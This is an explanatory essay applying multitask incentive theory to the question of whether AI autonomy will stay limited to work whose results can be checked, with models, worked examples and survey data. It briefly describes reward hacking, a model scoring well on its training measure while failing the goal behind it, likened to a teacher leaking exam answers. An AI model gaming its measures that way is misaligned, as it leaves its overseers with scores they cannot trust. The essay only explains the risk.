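# Multitask incentive problems and whether AI autonomy will be limited to measurable work

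## Background: jobs with several parts, and what it means to hand one to an AI system

The multitask problem arises when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured parts, workers shift effort toward those and away from the others, which may matter more. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the problem its best-known mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and their first example was a dispute over how to pay schoolteachers.

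The debate was about whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and care more about how their students did. Opponents expected teachers to drop what standardized exams don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or improving how students speak and write, and to spend the time on the narrow basic skills that the exam covers. They preferred a flat wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows that the opponents can be right, even when the test is a good measure of the skills it covers. The result depends on teachers doing some of the unmeasured teaching without extra pay, because a flat wage gets very little work from someone who only works for bonuses.

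Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a cruder case in a footnote. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide basic-skills tests to raise her performance rating. She raised the score without teaching even the basic skills it measured, which is a different problem from putting too much effort into them. Tighter exam security would have stopped her, but it wouldn't have encouraged teachers to foster curiosity.

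Factories have the same problem. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but their quality may fall. If it then inspects the pieces closely, the neglect may shift to the shared machines, as workers wear them out to keep up both speed and quality.

### Principals, agents and what they can know

Economists call the party that hands over work the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward changes when measured performance changes by one unit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay is a straight line:

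$$w = \alpha x + \beta$$

Here $x$ is measured performance, $\beta$ is the fixed part of the wage and $\alpha$ is the incentive strength. Suppose a school pays a teacher $50,000 a year plus $300 for each point by which the class average rises. Then $\alpha$ is $300 per point, whereas on a flat salary it is zero. Employers may use both arrangements for similar work, as when a publication pays its freelancers by the word and its staff reporters a fixed wage.

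In a job with one part, $\alpha$ determines how hard the agent works and how much risk the agent carries, and in a job with several parts it also determines how the agent divides attention among them. A principal may therefore want to weaken a reward that motivates people well, or divide the job between two people.

How serious the problem is depends on what the principal can find out about the work. It helps to distinguish observing, measuring and verifying, which people often confuse.

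Observing work means seeing it or its result. A homeowner with a builder in the kitchen can observe whether the builder is courteous, attends to detail, and gives helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom still treat these qualities as unmeasurable. The homeowner has no record of them that both sides would accept as a basis for payment, as they would the completion date.

Measuring work means recording its quality accurately and cheaply enough to reward or reject it. In the model, each measure reflects the agent's effort on some part of the job plus a random error, and an activity is unmeasurable if that error has infinite variance. Most real work falls between this extreme and perfect measurement.

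To verify work is to establish, after delivery, that the result is correct. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a finished formal proof, even if the mathematician spent a year on it unobserved. Computer code comes close to this when its tests are adequate, but that is a demanding condition. A school exam measures without verifying, and the Greenville scores misrepresented the students. The verification cost of a piece of work is the time and money needed to establish whether it is good. This is close to nothing for a formal proof, but a change in a company's research strategy may take several years to assess, and people will still disagree afterward.

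### How an AI system comes to do a task

Most current AI systems for office and technical work are built on a large language model, which acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, repeatedly making small adjustments to it. Nobody grades the model at this stage on whether it can write a good legal brief or lesson plan. It becomes able to continue such documents because the text contains examples of them, good and bad. The model thus learns to imitate many kinds of work, including kinds that no one knows how to score.

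In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, some process scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model toward whatever scored higher. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that this requires a system that can start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded by an automated process. A programming exercise with tests meets all three conditions, but choosing a research direction for a laboratory doesn't comfortably meet any, because the laboratory can't start the year over, gets few tries, and has no program to score the result. For such work, Karpathy writes, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that training on other things carries over.

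The scorer can be a set of tests or any other automated evaluator, meaning a program or AI model that grades work in place of a person. Developers also train on ratings from people. An AI grader can score an essay, but the score may be wrong.

Then somebody puts the model to use. An AI agent, as the evaluation nonprofit METR uses the term in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages the interaction. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, the model picks the next step, and this goes on until the job ends or the budget runs out. (The engineers' "agent" is narrower than the economists'. An AI agent becomes an agent in both senses once someone hands it work.)

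AI autonomy is how much an AI system decides and does before a person reviews the work. A programmer who accepts or rejects each suggested line gives the system almost no autonomy, while a firm that starts an agent on a database migration on Monday and reads the result on Thursday gives it a good deal. An organization chooses how much autonomy to give a system, and that amount need not match how good the system is.

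METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can manage. It is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the agent succeeds with some stated reliability, often 50%. It does not measure autonomy, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run alone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the time horizon of the best public models was about a human work week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

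### The training score and the check in use

When a teacher's pay depends on students' exam results, the school uses the results to judge the teacher's performance, and they also influence how the teacher teaches. With AI systems, measuring performance and shaping behavior are separate tasks, and different parties usually do them.

The developer applies the training score before any customer sees the model. The score has to be automatic or nearly so, because training takes a vast number of attempts, and it changes what the model tends to do from then on. The organization that handed over the work carries out the check in use, which comes later. This check can be slow and expensive, and a person can do it, as when a lawyer reads a draft contract. It determines whether one piece of work is released, and it doesn't change the model unless someone feeds the results back into training. Nothing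 at this stage corresponds very closely to $\alpha$, since a firm can't offer its coding agent a bonus, and it isn't obvious how much of the economics still applies.

Either one can exist without the other. Suppose a model became very good at programming by practising on exercises with tests, and now works on a company's old billing system, which has never had any. The company has no easy way to check the model's work, even though the developer had a score to train it on. METR gives a related warning about its own results, which come from tasks that, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have success criteria a program can evaluate. When METR graded agents' work as a whole instead of by algorithm, performance dropped substantially.

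METR saw something like the reverse when it had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. They could apparently tell good designs from bad ones, but the models' training probably lacked an automatic score for this work. The same article says reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

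Whether anyone can measure this work is therefore two questions, one about training and one about use. Without a training score, AI systems may never become good at the work. Without a check in use, a careful organization will hesitate to leave even good systems alone with it. A wrong score causes the same problem as with the Greenville teacher, in a form that AI researchers call reward hacking, where the model scores well on the measure but fails at what the measure was for.

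### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents now handle technical jobs that take people days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an internal system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model for technical work, reports that the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. The model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, up from 17.9% for its predecessor. Performance is uneven even within one field. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and finish 46% of two-to-four-hour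 research tasks unaided, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

### The question, and five views of it

Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that an employer who can divide the work freely should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. If an AI system takes the first worker's place, this becomes a forecast that organizations will give AI systems autonomy only where they can check the results, and will keep people on the work they can't measure.

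Whether that forecast is right is the question, and there are five main views on where AI autonomy will go:

- AI will stay on work whose results someone can check, since developers need a score to train it and organizations need a check before they rely on it.
- The limit is real but will recede, because checking is itself getting cheaper, partly through AI systems that grade the work of other AI systems.
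- Organizations will change the work to suit the machine: they will standardize it, which means making tasks, inputs and outputs uniform enough to compare and count, and then measure it and automate it.
- In uncertain settings, where the principal doesn't know the best method in advance, it pays to delegate widely, leave the method to the agent and judge by results, a practice known as output-based evaluation.
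- Competition will put AI on work that nobody checks, because a firm that waits for a good check loses ground to rivals that don't wait.

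## The multitask model: why bonuses are weakened and jobs are divided

The model starts from a trade-off that exists even when a job has only one task. An employer who wants more effort ties pay to measured performance, but measured performance depends partly on luck, so pay then does too. Most people would take a somewhat lower wage to avoid that risk, so the employer has to pay more on average to hire a worker who has other offers. Economists had studied this trade-off since around 1970, and Holmstrom and Milgrom extended it to jobs with several tasks.

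### The pieces of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks; call these efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$. Effort has a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$, in money terms, which covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else the agent could have done with the time. It also produces a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ for the principal, who can't see the efforts and may not be able to see $B$ either. (A school can't look up what its pupils' curiosity will be worth in thirty years.) The principal does see a noisy signal of effort on the measurable task:

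$$x = t_1 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random error with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Pay follows the linear formula from the previous section, $w = \alpha x + \beta$.

An agent who dislikes risk values uncertain pay at less than its average. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The contract is then worth this much to the agent:

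$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

The last term is the risk premium, and $r$ measures how averse the agent is to risk. If luck alone gives the class average a standard deviation of five points, the teacher who earns $300 for each point has a bonus with a standard deviation of $1,500. With $r$ at 0.0001 per dollar, she would give up about $112 a year to avoid the uncertainty. At $600 a point she would give up $450, because the premium grows with the square of $\alpha$.

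The principal expects to keep $B - \alpha t_1 - \beta$. Adding the two sides together cancels the wage, which leaves the total surplus:

$$S = B(t_1,t_2) - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

The fixed payment $\beta$ only decides how the two parties share $S$, so both can gain from the $\alpha$ that makes $S$ largest. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Nobel prize, derives the answer for a job with a single task worth 1 per unit of effort:

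$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 C''}$$

$C''$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. When it is small, the agent responds a lot to a bonus, so a stronger bonus is worthwhile. With a perfect measure, $\alpha^*$ is 1, and the agent receives the full value of every extra unit. Noise and risk aversion lower $\alpha^*$, but never to zero. This prediction was a problem for the theory, because many employees receive a fixed wage even where their employer has good measures of output.

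The model uses a straight-line wage partly for mathematical convenience. The economist James Mirrlees had shown that in the one-task model an employer can do almost perfectly with a flat wage plus a drastic punishment for extremely bad results, but nobody pays workers this way. Holmström's answer is that real workers see their results as they come in and adjust. A salesperson who has already reached a monthly target, or can no longer reach it, will push sales into next month. With a straight-line wage, the next sale always pays the same, so there is nothing to gain by waiting. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, mentions a case at the food company Heinz, where division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. Holmström and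 Milgrom had proved in 1987 that a straight-line wage is the best contract when the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching the results. Gibbons calls the assumptions behind that proof quite strong. Holmström and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and acknowledged that they were stretching it further.

### Adding a task that nobody can measure

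Suppose now that the principal has no usable signal of $t_2$, so that pay can't depend on it. The agent puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

The subscripts denote derivatives. $C_1$ is the cost of a little more effort on task 1, and $C_{12}$ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks compete for the agent's time or energy.

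If the principal raises $\alpha$ slightly, the agent does more of task 1. The condition $C_2 = 0$ still has to hold, which means that $t_2$ has to move as well:

$$\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha} = \frac{1}{C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}}, \qquad \frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\,\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha}$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort that disappears for each unit of measured effort gained. The surplus stops rising at the point where

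$$(B_1 - \alpha)\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha} + B_2\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} - r\sigma^2\alpha = 0$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. Substituting the two responses and solving for $\alpha$ gives the paper's equation 7:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The denominator is the old penalty for risk in a slightly different form. The numerator is new and equals the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

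Measurement error on task 1 appears only in the denominator. If the numerator is zero, a better measure of task 1 doesn't help at all, and the best bonus stays at zero even when the measure is perfect. The other surprise is that $C_{12}$ enters the formula but the corresponding term for $B$ doesn't. Whether two tasks compete depends on the agent's own cost of doing them together, however well their results combine for the employer. (That also makes it a real question whether the result carries over to an AI system, which has no obvious private cost of effort.)

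### A worked example

Let task 1 be teaching the basic skills on the exam and task 2 be encouraging curiosity. Give the teacher this cost function:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 t_2 - (t_1 + t_2)$$

The final bracket makes the first units of teaching a pleasure, so she does some of both without a bonus. Let both kinds of teaching be equally valuable, $B = t_1 + t_2$, and set $r\sigma^2 = 1$. Her two conditions become $t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 - 1 = \alpha$ and $t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 - 1 = 0$, and solving them gives

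$$t_1 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha, \qquad t_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$$

Each unit of exam teaching that the bonus brings in costs half a unit of the other kind. Equation 7 gives the best bonus directly, since $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)} = \frac{2}{7}$$

The surplus works out to $S = 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha - \tfrac{7}{6}\alpha^2$, which peaks at the same place.

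| Bonus $\alpha$ | Measured effort $t_1$ | Unmeasured effort $t_2$ | Surplus $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2/7 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 4/7 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

If the school could see and dictate both efforts, it would choose 1.33 of each, for a surplus of 2.67. The best bonus closes only a small part of the gap between the surplus under a fixed wage and 2.67. Any bonus above 4/7 is worse than none. A bonus of 1, which would be right for a single perfectly measured task, reduces effort on encouraging curiosity to zero.

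In this example, output $B$ is higher with the full bonus (2.00) than with the fixed wage (1.33). But the extra effort costs the teacher exactly as much as it is worth to the school, because she puts all of it into one task, and the bonus adds a risk premium of 0.50. An employer who looked only at output would miss these costs and think the bonus a success.

Changing the numbers one at a time shows what matters most:

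- If the tasks didn't compete at all ($C_{12} = 0$), the best bonus would be 1/2, as for a single task.
- If they helped each other ($C_{12} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$), it would be 6/7. A teacher who finds that curious pupils are easier to drill in basic skills can have a strong bonus on the exam.
- If encouraging curiosity were worth twice as much per unit, so that $B = t_1 + 2t_2$, the numerator would be $1 - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$, and a fixed wage would be best.
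- If it were worth three times as much, the formula would give $-2/7$, a fine for good exam results. A teacher can always get worse results for free, so in practice the school would stop at zero.

Without the pleasure term, the teacher does no unmeasured work whatever the bonus, so a bonus can't reduce it. The school should then pay a bonus of 1/2, as if exam teaching were the whole job, because a fixed wage would get no work at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore assume, in a footnote to the teacher example and for the rest of the paper, that the agent does some unmeasured work even without extra pay for it. Field studies can test how much people neglect unmeasured work when a bonus rewards only measured work.

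### When the best bonus is none

In the example, a small bonus is still better than a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes jobs where even the smallest bonus does harm, which they illustrate with home remodeling. Remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant and lateness is easy to measure.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the builder's cost depends only on total hours, regardless of how they are divided among the parts of the job. The second is that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without any of the unmeasured part, such as attention to detail.

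With a fixed wage, the builder works until further hours would become unpleasant. The builder doesn't care how those hours are split, so the homeowner can ask for the best split and get it. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on detail, for the same effort. The builder then spends every hour on speed, and the job is worthless because the detail is neglected.

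This argument doesn't depend on risk, so the proposition holds even for a builder who doesn't mind it. In the older theory, by contrast, risk was the main reason for weakening a bonus. The sudden collapse, though, comes from the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. A real builder with some pride in the work would presumably neglect detail gradually, as the teacher does in the table.

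Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that commercial buildings are more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check their quality. On this account, whether a contract rewards speed depends on how well the buyer can measure everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge that homeowners' contracts may lack completion clauses because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void such a clause.

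Their Proposition 2 applies the same reasoning to equipment and goodwill, which are hard to value and easy to run down. An employee who uses the firm's assets should get a fixed wage, since a bonus on this year's output would encourage neglect of the assets. A contractor who owns the assets already has a reason to look after them, and needs a strong bonus on output to keep from putting too much effort into their care. Fast-food chains fit this pattern. The operator of a franchised restaurant pays at most 10% of sales in royalties and so keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit incentive pay. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics firms and found that difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force instead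 of using independent representatives. Their studies came out in the mid-1980s, before the model, so they show that it can account for known facts, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

### Rules in place of bonuses

A principal who can't safely use a bonus can instead restrict what the agent may do. Propositions 3 and 4 show when to do so. The agent has one task for the principal, which the principal measures imperfectly, and some personal activities that benefit only the agent, such as private calls or selling another company's products. The principal can forbid an activity outright but can't limit how much of it the agent does. In an office, for example, a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours.

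In this version of the model, total working time depends only on the bonus, so each hour of personal business means one less hour on the principal's task. The principal should allow a personal activity if the agent gains more from the hours spent on it than those hours would have produced on the principal's task. The number of hours depends on the bonus, because the agent continues the activity until another hour of it is worth no more to the agent than the bonus for an hour on the principal's task.

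Suppose an hour of the main task is worth 1, and $h$ hours of some personal activity are worth $2\sqrt{h}$ to the agent. At a bonus of 0.8, the agent spends about 1.6 hours on the activity and gains 2.5, so the principal should allow it. At a bonus of 0.4, the agent spends 6.25 hours on it and gains only 5, so the principal should ban the same activity.

Proposition 3 generalizes this. The stronger the agent's reward for the main job, the more freedom the agent should have. Under Proposition 4, the best bonus is weaker when performance is harder to measure, so the principal should forbid more. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this difficulty in measuring performance, and expect people who work from home to have more of their pay tied to results. Holmström's lecture slides, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, extend the pattern to supervision.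 Employees typically have weak bonuses, many constraints and close monitoring of how they work, whereas contractors have strong bonuses, few constraints and close monitoring of what they deliver.

The principal may forbid one personal activity and allow another that is worth less per hour, because the agent would be tempted to spend too long on the more valuable one.

In these propositions, freedom means being allowed to pursue personal business. This is close to autonomy in the ordinary sense but not the same, because the model does not include agents who know better than the principal how to do the job.

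### Dividing the work between two people

So far the tasks in the job have been fixed. If the principal can change which tasks each worker does, the conflict between measured and unmeasured work may go away, because a worker can't neglect a task that belongs to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how to assign many small tasks to two identical workers.

Proposition 5 is that each task should have exactly one person responsible for it. A worker will spend time on a task only if the bonus on it matches the cost of that worker's time, even if the task takes only a few minutes. Two people who share a task each need the full bonus, so each bears the full risk from its measurement error. If each of them has whole tasks instead, they can do the same work with half the risk.

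Under Proposition 6, if the two workers carry different workloads, the one with the lighter load should have all the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should have all those that are easiest to measure. Suppose there are ten tasks, each needing 0.1 units of attention, and a worker who supplies $T$ units in total bears a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2$. The employer can measure six of the tasks perfectly but has only noisy measures of the other four, with $r\sigma^2 = 0.4$ for each.

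If each worker takes five tasks, both need a bonus of 0.5, which is what an extra unit of attention costs them. Effort then costs 0.25 in total and risk costs 0.20, whichever five tasks each worker has. If instead one worker takes the six easy tasks and the other takes the four noisy ones, the second worker is less busy, so a bonus of 0.4 is enough. The cost of effort rises to 0.26 because the loads are unequal, but the cost of risk falls to 0.13 because the noisy tasks now carry the weaker bonus. The employer gets the same work for 0.39 instead of 0.45.

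In Proposition 7, the employer also chooses the workloads. Although the two workers are identical, treating them equally is never best if the tasks differ in how easy they are to measure. The worker whose tasks are easier to measure should have a heavier workload and a stronger bonus. The forecast that AI systems will take the measurable job is based on this result.

It also rests on the most doubtful assumption in the paper, that the principal can regroup tasks at will. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", and give the example of a factory worker who can always make a part faster by taking less care. No employer can assign the speed to one person and the care to another. They list other limits too. If tasks are large, the wish to keep workloads even may reverse some of the results. If luck affects two tasks in the same way, the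 employer has a separate reason to give them to different people, because comparing the two then lets the employer filter out the luck. The model also ignores that some tasks are easier to do together, which is often why they are in one job.

### When the measure itself points the wrong way

In the 1991 propositions, each measure tracks effort on a particular task, with varying accuracy. Many real measures, such as profit or sales counts, mix tasks in the wrong proportions. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally fails to produce the ideal effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) and Baker's later papers (2000, 2002) expressed this in a form that makes the loss easy to calculate.

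Gibbons gives a plain version with two tasks. Let the true value of the work be $f_1t_1 + f_2t_2$ and the measure be $g_1t_1 + g_2t_2$ plus noise. The tasks don't compete, and effort costs $\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2$. An agent with bonus $\alpha$ supplies $t_1 = \alpha g_1$ and $t_2 = \alpha g_2$. The bonus can make the agent work more or less, but the measure fixes the proportions. For an agent who is neutral about risk, the best bonus is

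$$\alpha^* = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows $(f_1, f_2)$ and $(g_1, g_2)$. The ratio of lengths only corrects for units. The angle captures the distortion, meaning the gap between how the agent divides effort and how the principal would divide it. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best contract achieves a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the ideal surplus.

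By this standard, a single measure can capture nearly all of the surplus or none of it. If the tasks are worth 3 and 2 per unit of effort and the measure rises by 2 and 1, $\cos^2\theta$ is about 0.98, so less than 2% of the surplus is lost even though the measure gets both weights wrong. If both tasks are worth 1 but the measure picks up only the first, half the surplus is lost. If the measure responds only to worthless activity, all of it is lost.

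In the case Holmström calls manipulation, $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, so only task 1 has value, but task 2 raises the score just as much. The best bonus is 1/2, which recovers half the ideal surplus. A bonus of 1 recovers none, because the agent's effort on the worthless task cancels the gain from the useful one. Holmström compares this to the Wells Fargo scandal. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer, measured their performance daily and kept tightening the targets. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The empty accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

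A good performance measure moves with true value when the agent changes its actions. Baker's later work, as Gibbons explains it, shows why a past correlation between the measure and true value can mislead. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price correlate well because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, but this doesn't show that they respond the same way to the manager's actions. Earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager who earns a bonus on them can raise them by cutting long-term investment.

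Noise still matters alongside distortion. In Feltham and Xie's formula the surplus with a risk-averse agent is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(f_1g_1 + f_2g_2)^2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

Budde writes the surplus achieved as the ideal surplus multiplied by $\cos^2\theta$ and by a second fraction, which falls as noise rises. If both tasks are worth 1, a noisy measure that weights them equally and has $r\sigma^2 = 1$ keeps two thirds of the ideal surplus, while an exact measure of task 1 alone keeps half. The noisy measure is better until $r\sigma^2$ reaches 2. So "hard to measure" can mean either that the measure is noisy or that it doesn't weight the tasks by their value, and more precise measurement fixes only the first problem.

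The angle works only if the tasks are equally hard for the agent and neither makes the other easier or harder, a limitation that is the main subject of Budde's paper. Budde gives an example in which only task 1 has direct value but doing either task makes the other easier. A measure that rewards both tasks equally looks bad by the angle, with a $\cos^2\theta$ of one half, but the true figure is three quarters because the agent would do some of task 2 anyway. If the agent is risk averse enough, the principal should even prefer this measure to one that matches the value of the work exactly. A measure's usefulness depends on the effort it brings about, and nobody can work that out from the measure without knowing how hard the tasks are for the agent and how they affect each other.

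All of these models also restrict pay to measures that a court could enforce, which is too strict for pay inside a firm. At the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which is famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on a supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability, according to Gibbons. No contract can compel the firm to judge fairly, so the arrangement lasts only while the firm would lose more by breaking its word than it would save on the bonus. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) found that better objective measures can lead a firm to put more weight on such opinions, because more accurate measures make the working relationship more valuable and so give the firm less reason to cheat. The 1991 model can't represent this effect because it draws a strict line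 between what pay can depend on and what it can't.

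## First view: AI will be kept to work whose results can be checked

Two arguments support this view. The learning argument is that AI systems become best at work that developers can score. The trust argument is that a principal should delegate only work it can check.

### AI gets best at what it can practise

Karpathy writes that in about 1980, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether a job followed a procedure that a programmer could write down, as typing and bookkeeping did. Developers now specify an objective instead, and training searches for a neural network that does well on it. The procedure can remain unknown, but someone must be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

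Karpathy's three conditions for reinforcement learning amount to a requirement that an AI system be able to practise the work. He expects fast progress in work that meets this requirement, such as mathematics and programming, possibly beyond the best human experts. Progress lags in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

Practice of this kind requires checking to be easy, and it is often much easier than doing the work. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works, though not whether it has a security hole. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. To check the sum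 of two 900-digit numbers, for example, one has to add them again. Checking an idea can also be far harder than proposing it. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable Wei means that:

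- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, beyond passing or failing them

Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking, works on problems that have all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years.

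As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports the law's claim that AI improves quickly on checkable tasks, but it can't show that AI improves slowly on the others because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. The fourth property also covers two problems that the incentive models separate. Random errors in a score largely average out over a great many attempts, but if the score consistently rewards the wrong thing, more practice makes the model better at the wrong thing.

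*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which language models checked answers that they or other models had produced. Checking was more accurate relative to solving, and improved results more, on mathematics problems, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle than on tasks such as recalling facts, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

Some people who expect very rapid progress are still less certain about work that is hard to verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would be able to do programming from end to end within ten years, and probably within one or two. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article by the investment firm Wing, quotes his one remaining doubt "even on long timescales", which concerned tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like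 the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. Amodei called this a little bit of uncertainty, which is much weaker than a forecast that AI will fail at these tasks.

### Which jobs the learning argument picks out

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, applied the argument to every occupation in the US economy. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a US database of what people do at work, and asked how feasible it would be for an AI system to learn each one by reinforcement learning. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the scoring. It gave zero to any task that needs a physical body, which was 43.9% of those it scored. It rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

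- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one instance to the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how often feedback arrives, and how specific it is
- how easily software can do the task without working through screens designed for people
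- whether the task leaves a product that someone can grade on its own

The RL Feasibility Index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to 0–100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

| Occupation or group | Index |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 75.5 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations (group) | 56.1 |
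| Office and administrative support (group) | 53.2 |
| Business and financial occupations (group) | 50.4 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry (group) | 11.0 |
| Construction (group) | 7.6 |
| Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations | 0 |

The jobs at the bottom of this table are there because they involve physical work, which has little to do with how easily their results can be measured. A stonemason's wall, for example, is easier to inspect than a chief executive's strategy. The digital tasks matter more for the first view. Among these, verification scored 5.2 on average, the second-lowest of the eight dimensions after variability (4.4), while leaving a gradable product scored 6.6. A typical office task therefore produces something a person can look at, but judging whether it is any good is harder.

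Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared their index with an older measure by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Across all occupations the correlation is 0.91, largely because both measures give physical work low scores. Among digital tasks it falls to 0.38, and it is slightly negative when the older measure is scored by people. Biochemists, physicists, editors and writers score high on time saved but low on the index. On the first view, people in these jobs will use AI constantly and still have to judge its output. Executives have the lowest average index score of any seniority level, at 34.2, compared with 42.9 for mid-level staff.

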